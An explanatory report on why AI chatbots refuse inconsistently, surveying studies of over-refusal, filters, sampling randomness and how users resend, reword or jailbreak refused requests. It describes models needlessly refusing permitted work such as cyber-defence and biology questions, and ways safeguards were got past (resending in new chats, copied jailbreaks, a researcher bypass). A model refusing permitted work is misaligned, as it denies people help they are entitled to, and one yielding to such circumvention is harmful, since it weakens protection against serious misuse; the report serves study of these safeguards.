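# What inconsistent refusals teach users about getting around AI safeguards

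## Refusals, their errors, and the claim to be tested

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Developers build refusals into chatbots to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computers, and any measure with this purpose is a safeguard. Safeguards also stop people who intend no harm. Suppose someone with a frozen computer asks how to kill a program, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with killing. When they make the same harmless request without the word "kill", they get clear steps.

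That example is invented, but researchers have recorded similar ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. They also found that minimal changes to a prompt could turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse. The person with the frozen computer has now seen a chatbot refuse a request and then answer it after a small change in wording. They may have learned only that the chatbot handles one verb badly, or they may have learned that a refusal is something to get around. The second lesson could matter a good deal if it carries over to dangerous requests.

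### Where a refusal comes from

Several safeguards could have produced that first reply. One is training, in which the developer gives the model examples of requests it should decline until it declines similar ones on its own. Another is a filter (or classifier), a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them, whatever the main model would have done. Companies also check accounts for patterns of misuse across conversations, and some loosen safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked (verified access). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes trained refusals, filters and misuse analysis around Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. No layer is a perfect defence, but together they make the model very hard to misuse.

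The mix of model refusals and filter blocks differs greatly between products. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless, to six models and recorded what, if anything, stopped each one. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals itself. A filter stopped another 794 prompts, 517 of them harmless according to the test sets they came from, so about half of what looks like Opus 5's caution came from a filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 filter blocks, and two of the six models had none. This split helps explain how Anthropic could report very low rates of needless refusal from Fable 5 itself on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, even though the model launched with filters that stopped almost all biology questions, as the company acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

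Jordan could separate the layers because the programming interface returns a code with each block. Someone typing into a chat window gets much less information. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked regular chatbot users in the UK how they had noticed a refusal. Most often the chatbot had shown them its policy or withheld the information they wanted; some had just seen an error. None of these signs identifies the layer, and the stated reason is not much help either. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, but in 2% of cases a filter intervened and the only response was an error, with no reason given.

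Fable 5 is more open about this than most models. When a filter fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the filters read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. The substitute model also has safeguards and may block the request again. But Anthropic first planned to degrade answers silently for people who seemed to be developing rival models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. After an outcry, the company made that safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

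### Two errors and one threshold

A system that must either answer or refuse can be wrong in two ways.

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmless and permitted | Useful answer | Needless refusal |
| The answer would give real help towards serious harm | Harmful compliance | Necessary refusal |

Researchers call a needless refusal an over-refusal or false refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as P(refusal | benign prompt) and the harmful compliance rate as P(unsafe output | toxic prompt). A single overall refusal rate combines benign and toxic prompts, so it can't show which error a model is making.

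Many real requests don't fit clearly into any one row. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. For such dual-use questions, a model can choose partial compliance, giving general information but leaving out the details that someone could use for harm.

In effect, a filter scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a line. Lowering the line catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones that resemble them, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no line eliminates both errors. Anthropic deliberately sets its line low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". For Fable 5 it made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. Researchers at Amazon then found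 a way past the safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Although weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a good filter can block mostly harmless requests. In an invented example, a filter receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 in every 100 blocks are needless, and most of the people blocked will have a fair complaint.

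A filter can reduce both errors by better separating the scores of harmful and harmless requests. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology filter to exempt harmless uses, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the filter on new data. In its tests, biology questions triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often, while the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. Some of that gain probably comes from moving the threshold, because Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary shifting into the former safety margin. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a later model, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests with safeguards that Anthropic calls as strong as before. Both percentages count only blocks, so measuring how much of the improvement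 comes from better separation would also require the share of harmful requests that got through before and after.

Research on needless refusals began in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe questions and 200 unsafe contrasts. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions, apparently because it reacted to words like "kill" and missed their meaning. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) then used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless lookalikes, producing 80,000 test prompts. The six current models that Jordan tested wrote refusals to fewer than 3% of the XSTest questions, but they still refused between 6% and 33% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts.

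OR-Bench also seemed to show that the trade-off is nearly unavoidable. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two errors in 21 open-weight models (r = −0.032). The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different models and measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe output, so a model that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly does badly only on the first measure. Comparing models also doesn't show what happens when a developer moves the threshold on one of them, though it can show that some models are better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B needlessly refused 0.80% and complied harmfully with 0.16%,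 compared with 40.70% and 11.70% for Airavata-7B.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Users don't see error rates, which are averages, but they can see a decision change. A refusal is inconsistent if the decision changes when the user repeats the request, rewords it or moves it to another context while still asking for the same thing.

The simplest kind of inconsistency appears when the same prompt is run more than once. A chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can refuse a prompt now and answer it a minute later. Jordan took harmless prompts that had been refused and ran them four more times on the same models. For a minority of the prompts, the decision varied between runs. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully remove the variation. Röttger and colleagues got slightly different responses from GPT-4 even with the setting at zero.

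Models also refuse some wordings of a request and answer others, as with the frozen computer, and users would have trouble predicting which. One version of Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft and then declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

A third source of variation is context, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), earlier messages, and any purpose the user states. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%. Some of this variation is good judgement. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for has given a reason to answer. But a stated purpose doesn't reliably affect whether a model refuses. In Jordan's test of matched requests that differed only in who would benefit, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refused the public-spirited and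 the self-serving versions at nearly the same rate.

Finally, the answer can depend on the date or the product. The day after Fable 5 came out, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal reply. The August biology update reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services that offer the same model. Anthropic also deliberately gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its greater hacking ability, and its filters are more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. To a user who thinks of both models as "Claude", this will just look like one chatbot behaving inconsistently.

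### Resending, reframing and jailbreaking

The word "jailbreak" is often used for every kind of response to a refusal, including resending and reframing. Resending means sending the same text again. Reframing means changing the wording or stated purpose of a refused request while still seeking the same answer. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to make a model give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. The person with the frozen computer reframed the request, which wasn't a jailbreak because no safeguard exists to keep people from closing programs. On its own help page, Anthropic tells blocked users that editing the message before retrying often helps.

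Research that merges these acts can badly mislead. Grosse and Ebert asked users whether they had ever tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first intentionally refused, and counted every yes, over a quarter of their sample, as jailbreaking. One of these users said that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of this behavior. Their figure is useful evidence that people push back against refusals, but it only weakly supports the claim that they attack safeguards.

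The boundary is blurred in places. The text of a request doesn't show intent, and Anthropic counts it as a minor jailbreak when someone gets past the filter only as far as the safety margin, where the answer is very unlikely to do harm. Asking for less is a separate matter. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten versions. Real users would have received something other than what they first asked for, so it is not inconsistent to answer the second request after refusing the first.

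### The claim as a chain

The claim is that inconsistent refusals teach people to get around safeguards, and that needless refusals thereby weaken the necessary ones. For that to be true, five things have to hold:

1. The inconsistency is visible to users.
2. People who meet a refusal retry.
3. Their retries succeed.
4. They generalise from what worked and share it.
5. Protection against serious harm falls as a result.

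Each link can fail even if the others hold. In Grosse and Ebert's 2024 survey, 58% of those who answered said no chatbot had ever refused them a task, so they can hardly have noticed refusals changing. People who are refused may give up or use a different tool. A retry may get the same refusal, particularly if it came from a filter with a wide margin. Those who succeed may conclude only that this chatbot is overcautious about protein, and may not tell anyone.

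Only the last link matters for safety, and it doesn't follow from the other four. A habit that gets harmless answers from an overcautious model may not work against a bioweapons filter. In June 2026, Anthropic's view was that no jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had produced the core harmful behaviours. Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to this chain. The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards were professionals, so their success isn't evidence that ordinary users had learned anything from refusals.

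## Why similar requests get different answers

The kind of retry that can overturn a refusal depends on what caused it. Resending the same request may be enough if the refusal happened by chance, but if a particular word triggered it, the user has to find that word.

### Chance

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

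p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with the start of a refusal or the start of an answer, and the refusal has a 90% chance at a temperature of 1. The chance of a refusal rises to about 96% at 0.7 and 99.9% at 0.3. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. The opening matters because the model writes the rest of the reply to fit it, and a reply that starts with an apology rarely goes on to give the steps.

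Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this randomness changes the decision. Larsen gave four open-weight models 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak text. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The models came from Meta, Alibaba and Google and were small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

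Larsen's main measure is the Safety Stability Index. For a prompt p,

SSI(p) = max_c(n_c) / N

where n_c is the number of replies with label c, and N is the number of runs, here 20. A prompt that gets 15 refusals, three partial answers and two full ones scores 15/20, or 0.75. The index is 1 when all the runs agree and about a third when the replies split evenly between the labels. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The flip rate is a cruder measure, the share of prompts that get at least two different decisions over the repeated runs.

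| Model | Flip rate, all 20 runs | Flip rate at temperature 0 (5 runs) | Flip rate at temperature 1 (5 runs) | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many times each prompt was run. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one different decision is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the prompt will probably count as a flip. But someone who sends it twice has less than a 10% chance of getting two different decisions. The 18–28% range therefore overstates how often a user who tries once or twice would notice a flip, especially because Larsen's 20 runs mix four temperatures and a chat user normally stays at one.

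Higher temperatures made the decisions less stable, as the formula suggests. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The mean index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most prompts got the same decision at every temperature.

Some prompts flipped even at temperature zero, where the model makes no random draws. Larsen suggests rounding as the likely cause. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last digits. That can be enough to decide a near-tie between two tokens, and the replies diverge from there. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text on all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

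Some of the flips come from the judge. Among prompts whose five replies at temperature zero were identical, Larsen found that Claude had still given the replies mixed labels for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts and 1 of 643 Llama prompts. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop isn't a clean estimate of judge error, because borderline replies are also the ones on which judges disagree.

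The average flip rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. If they count as refusals, it falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. So for roughly one harmful prompt in nine, these models sometimes answered in full and sometimes refused or gave only a partial answer.

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. Of the 118 hacking requests, 22% were unstable, and of the 15 self-harm requests, none were. Larsen suspects that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is a harm at all. Fifteen prompts are too few to say much about self-harm in general. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model that scores refusing and answering almost equally will often switch between them, and this is most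 likely where its training examples were mixed or absent. Within each model, prompts that got more full answers also tended to be less stable.

Larsen also estimated how many times someone would have to send a prompt to get a full answer. In 87% of the combinations of prompt and model, none of the 20 runs gave one. Among the other 13% (454 combinations), the median was two attempts, and 69% needed no more than five. These 454 pool any copyright requests with dangerous ones, so the median can't show how often resending a prompt yields help towards serious harm.

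Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as inconsistent. The four models ran without a system prompt or an external filter. When Jordan reran harmless prompts that had been refused, the decision varied for a minority of them, which suggests that chance still plays some part in whether current commercial models refuse.

### What safety training ties refusals to

A model can refuse one wording of a request nearly every time and another almost never. Chance can't explain that difference, so we need to look at what the model learns from its safety training.

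In its simplest form, this training uses harmful requests paired with refusals. To keep the model from refusing everything, the developer mixes in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests paired with answers)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing, but the formula doesn't mark which part of a harmful request makes it harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the request also contains a polite plea for help, a video and a product endorsement, and training rewards the model for refusing the whole combination. The model therefore learns to refuse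 partly in response to the harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

To test this, they had GPT-4o take harmful training requests and remove only what made them harmful. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They checked that GPT-4o would answer each cleaned-up version, then had it write three more versions, each less like the original. Finally, they gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 8B that had refused very little, and counted how many of the harmless requests it now refused.

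| Harmless test request | Before safety training | Trained only on refusals (α = 1) | Trained on both (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with the harm removed | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Light paraphrase | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Some details dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Only the general aim left | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

When the training data included harmless examples, refusals fell steadily as the wording became less similar to the training requests, although every version was equally harmless. Llama 2 showed the same pattern after a different kind of safety training. Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of ordinary harmless questions and found that those it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered.

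Two people who want the same harmless thing can get different answers if one of them happens to write something that resembles a harmful training example. Users find the pattern hard to guess because they have never seen those examples and because the triggers can be as bland as a request to make a video.

The experiment is much cruder than the safety training of a commercial chatbot. Even when Xue and colleagues mixed in about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions, their retrained Llama 3 refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems, which would make any product useless. Choosing harmless examples that contained the triggers cut this to 0.99%. That drop is good evidence for their explanation, and the method is a possible remedy. The experiment can't show how much of the needless refusal in today's large models has the same cause.

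### Defenders who write like attackers

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, so computer security is a natural place to look for this effect outside the laboratory. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They count every refusal as needless because the students were all allowed to do this work. They tested three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

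Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of prompts without them.

Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but they didn't pair each prompt with a reworded version. Their comparison is observational, based on prompts students wrote during the contest for whatever they needed at the time. Someone who writes "exploit" is probably doing a different task from someone who asks about log files, and refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. The grouping by task also relies on keywords, and "exploit" is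 one of those for vulnerability assessment, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of a word from that of the task.

A further comparison suggests that the models responded to more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. This fits the account of Xue and colleagues, in which a request is at risk of being refused when its overall content resembles harmful training examples, whether or not it contains a forbidden word.

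The embeddings also give a rough measure of how differently the models treated similar requests. For each refused prompt, Campbell and colleagues found the ten prompts closest to it in meaning. The models refused 32.7% of these neighbours, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered prompts. So refusals clustered, but the models answered about two thirds of the prompts most similar to a refused one.

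Most surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students claimed permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and only 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. This comparison is observational too, and students may have been more likely to mention their role when they expected trouble. Campbell and colleagues therefore had a language model remove the claim from prompts while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

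That is much closer to an experiment, and it suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals. A model might have learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers make them too, or the claim might mark the request as sensitive. But the evidence is thin. The published percentages imply that only about 130 prompts contained a claim, so the drop amounts to around ten refusals. Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the refused prompts but don't report resending them unchanged, and Larsen's results show that some refusals disappear on a second run without any change. Their most striking figure, a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that combine attack terms with a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about ten prompts.

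The refusal counts may also include replies that weren't refusals. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of why a file is potentially malicious would therefore count as a refusal, and answers about malware are more likely than others to contain those words. When three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, they counted 35.0% as refusals, while the program counted 50.0%. The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, and the gap between prompts with and without attack terms may be smaller too.

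The study is still useful because its prompts come from students who were working under pressure and needed the answers. Test sets such as XSTest use questions that researchers wrote to provoke refusals, which real users might never ask. We don't know how often current models would refuse the students' prompts, but Anthropic's account of Fable 5's newer filter, which flags more harmless coding and debugging work, suggests that the problem didn't end with the 2024 models.

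### Roles and surroundings

The text around a request can also change the answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of personas, which are instructions to the model to answer as a certain sort of person. They used 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and gave 16 open-weight models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. They set the temperature to zero to limit the role of chance.

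Refusal rates varied widely by task. Across personas, the models refused an average of 1.37% of the logic questions, 5.64% of the politeness ratings and 14.68% of the offensiveness ratings. Adding a persona to the offensiveness task raised refusals by 14 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and by 17 in the largest Qwen 1.5 model, which hadn't refused at all without one. Refusal rates also depended on which persona the prompt named. Over the two sensitive tasks, they averaged 14.67% for a Black persona, 12.34% for a white one, 4.32% for a man and 4.24% for an able-bodied person.

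These are clear cases of inconsistent refusal, since the text to be rated stays the same. But the researchers counted any reply that opens with a phrase like "as an AI" as a refusal, so in some cases the model may have been declining to play a person, not objecting to the task. The effect also shrank in more capable models, and several of the newest ones hardly refused under any persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research had overestimated the effect of personas, because refusals depended more on the choice of model and task. All 16 models have at most 32 billion parameters and are at least two years old.

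Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for many websites, provided evidence from a much stronger model. Anthropic had invited it to try Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability that Anthropic had not released publicly, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cloudflare used the model to look for flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. This version lacked the additional safeguards of Anthropic's public models, so the refusals came from the model itself.

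Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model's refusals were inconsistent. The model at first refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after someone made an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was exactly the same. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration of how an attacker could use one. The team got a different answer when it framed that request differently. Cloudflare adds that even the same request could get different answers from one run to the next.

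This last observation makes the others harder to interpret. If the decision varies between identical runs, a refusal followed by an answer doesn't prove that the change in between made the difference. Cloudflare would have had to run both versions many times and compare the rates to find out, and its post gives no counts. A user who sees one refusal and then one answer can't tell either, and will usually credit whatever they changed last.

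The report shows that, as of May 2026, even a very capable model could give opposite answers to equivalent tasks, at least in security work, where demonstrating a flaw helps both the person fixing it and anyone who wants to exploit it. Cloudflare concluded that the model's refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that any such model needs additional safeguards before general release.

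### New versions

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version may answer a request that the previous one refused. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues collected offensiveness ratings from models, the refusal rate among Meta's models of similar size fell from 76.54% for Llama 2 7B to 23.45% for Llama 3 8B and 6.12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Newer versions can also refuse more often. Google's refusal rate rose from 0.19% for Gemma 7B to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B.

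A filter can change with no visible sign, whereas people who choose a model by name know when they have changed versions. For example, Anthropic's August update cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model. Someone who was refused in July and got an answer in September might well credit better wording.

### Both errors in current models

Current models differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench*, a test of biology research prompts, compared 19 leading models in May 2026. Given the same prompts, the strictest model refused 94.6% of them and the most permissive refused 0.1%. The prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so these rates include both needless and necessary refusals.

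Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's preferred score, Youden's J, is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 scores more than 0.9 and Kimi K2.6 less than 0.1, even though both reliably refused the dangerous prompts. The 15 dangerous prompts are too few to reveal rare failures, but the result makes it hard to argue that a model has to refuse many harmless biology prompts in order to refuse the obviously dangerous ones.

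In the same test, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's programming interface than elsewhere, though the margin of error was wide (6 to 78 times when the analysis allows for differences between models). Nearly all of those refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests they came from a safeguard on the interface more than from the model's judgement of each case. This agrees with Jordan's results for Opus 5, where a filter produced many of the refusals.

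Older tests have become less useful for comparing current models. Stanford's AIMS lab now marks the XSTest questions of Röttger and colleagues as saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high to be distinguished. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, covers the opposite error, in which a model answers a harmful request. It reports how often jailbreak attacks succeed within one attempt. In requests for help with chemical weapons, they succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These rates describe deliberate attacks by skilled people, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get by trying again.

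On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, which covers both errors. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. It counts both so that a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The index draws on five tests, including a version of OR-Bench for needless refusals and a new test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

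Different mistakes can cancel out in a single score. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 78%. Yet the second model would let through ten times as many harmful requests as the first and frustrate far fewer people.

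Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined person could get, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But it doesn't measure what people experience when they use an open model through a company that has added filters.

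Average refusal rates also don't show how consistent a model is. Two models could each refuse 10% of harmless requests, but one always refuses the same tenth, while the other has a 10% chance of refusing any request each time it is sent. Resending a refused request never works on the first model and nearly always works on the second.

Artificial Analysis deliberately began its index with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out topics where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. That makes the scoring fairer, because few people would dispute which requests a model should refuse. But Larsen's models were least consistent on copyright, where it was unclear whether the request was harmful, and Cloudflare's trouble came from work that is legitimate when the right people do it. A model could score very well on the index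 and still answer requests like these inconsistently.

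## What people do after a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can send it again, change it, try a jailbreak, take it to another chatbot or drop it. The best evidence on what users choose comes from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations. The people in it got free access to OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and in return let researchers publish their chats.

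### Sending the same request again

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied 275,635 WildChat prompts that asked for a story. People who write stories with a chatbot tend to return to the same idea many times, and their requests often trigger safeguards. In this sample, 43.5% of the prompts had sexual, fetish or body-humour content. The models refused about 23% of those and 1.9% of the rest.

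Retries are easy to miss in chat logs because people often open a new conversation to make them. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore linked prompts by their text, whichever conversation they came from. They cut the opening of each prompt into overlapping runs of three words or word pieces, and measured how much two prompts A and B shared:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score for two prompts is the number of runs that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers put pairs that scored at least 0.5 in the same group, then connected each prompt to the most similar earlier one in its group. This produced a tree with the earliest version at its root and a new branch wherever the user went back and tried something else. If a group contained prompts from several internet addresses, the researchers counted the addresses as one person.

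For 94.2% of the prompts that had an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation. Comparing prompts only within conversations would have missed nearly all of these edits.

On sensitive topics, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were resends within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. People also resend prompts that the model has answered, presumably to get another version of the story, so refusals explain only about half of the 17%.

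For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal avoided another refusal. Multiplying this by the share of post-refusal prompts that were resends suggests that roughly 6% of all prompts sent after a refusal were resends that avoided another one. The true share could be a little different, because the study averages over users and trees in different ways. Some of these apparent successes may also be labelling errors. WildGuard, the program the researchers used to detect refusals, agreed with a second automated judge on 89% of replies in a separate study of similar logs.

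Resending a refused prompt seems to work better in a new conversation than in the same one. Among users who tried both, resends succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. Both rates are below 36%, probably because users whose first resend works have no reason to try the other setting, so this group is left with the users whose refusals were hardest to get past.

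The same selection could exaggerate the gap. If people usually resend in the same conversation first and open a new one only when that fails, their attempts in the same conversation will include many failures even if both approaches work equally well. A real difference is still plausible, because in the same conversation the model continues from text that includes the earlier refusal, which probably makes another refusal more likely.

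These all repeat the same text. They show that some people persist and sometimes succeed by chance, but they can't show that anyone has become better at reframing a request. A user might learn from them that starting a new conversation helps, but that is much cruder than knowing which words to change.

Long strings of edits aren't good evidence that users are trying to get around the safeguards, because most of the extra editing in explicit stories seems to come from sustained interest in the subject. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, trees with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as the others. When Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at trees without refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large.

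### Jailbreaks that come first

Deshmukh and colleagues also labelled the prompts that contained a jailbreak. In trees with at least one, the first was at the root 83.1% of the time. They suggest that people typically start with a jailbreak and less often turn to one after a refusal. If they are right, this is a serious problem for the claim that refusals teach people to get around safeguards, because most of these users had a plan before the model had refused anything.

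However, this result is likely even if many jailbreaks are reactions to refusals, because of how the study builds its trees. A tree holds only prompts that closely resemble each other. Suppose a model refuses a 100-word request, and the user puts 150 words of jailbreak text in front of it and tries again. The request contains 98 runs of three words and the new prompt contains 248, so J is 98/248, or about 0.4. That is too low to link them, so the new prompt starts its own tree with the jailbreak at the root, even though the user wrote it in response to a refusal. A jailbreak could appear partway through a tree only if it was short compared with the request, or if the user removed a similar amount of text.

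Even when a jailbreak truly is a user's first attempt, the user may have met a refusal before, perhaps a week earlier on a different subject or another service. They may also have picked up the jailbreak from someone else. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) describes a WildChat user who pasted in a well-known jailbreak with a note saying it came from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The user sent it twice, and the model refused once and answered once. This user had clearly planned the jailbreak, but whoever first wrote it may well have been reacting to refusals.

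Copied jailbreaks also make it harder to count people. If a hundred strangers paste the same text, Deshmukh and colleagues' method groups their prompts together and treats them as coming from one person. The 83.1% is therefore a share of trees, and the share of people could be quite different.

A fairer test would check whether a model had refused each user, on any request, in the hours or days before their first jailbreak. The study doesn't report this. Its result does rule out the idea that people usually start with a plain request and add a little more jailbreak text after each refusal, but it doesn't show how often people switch to a ready-made jailbreak after being refused.

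### Rewording, escalating and leaving

Kireyev used two datasets to study what users did after a refusal in the same conversation. One was WildChat, and the other was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of logs from a public demo site where people could choose between many models. Kireyev kept only first messages that an automated moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, because most refusals follow such messages.

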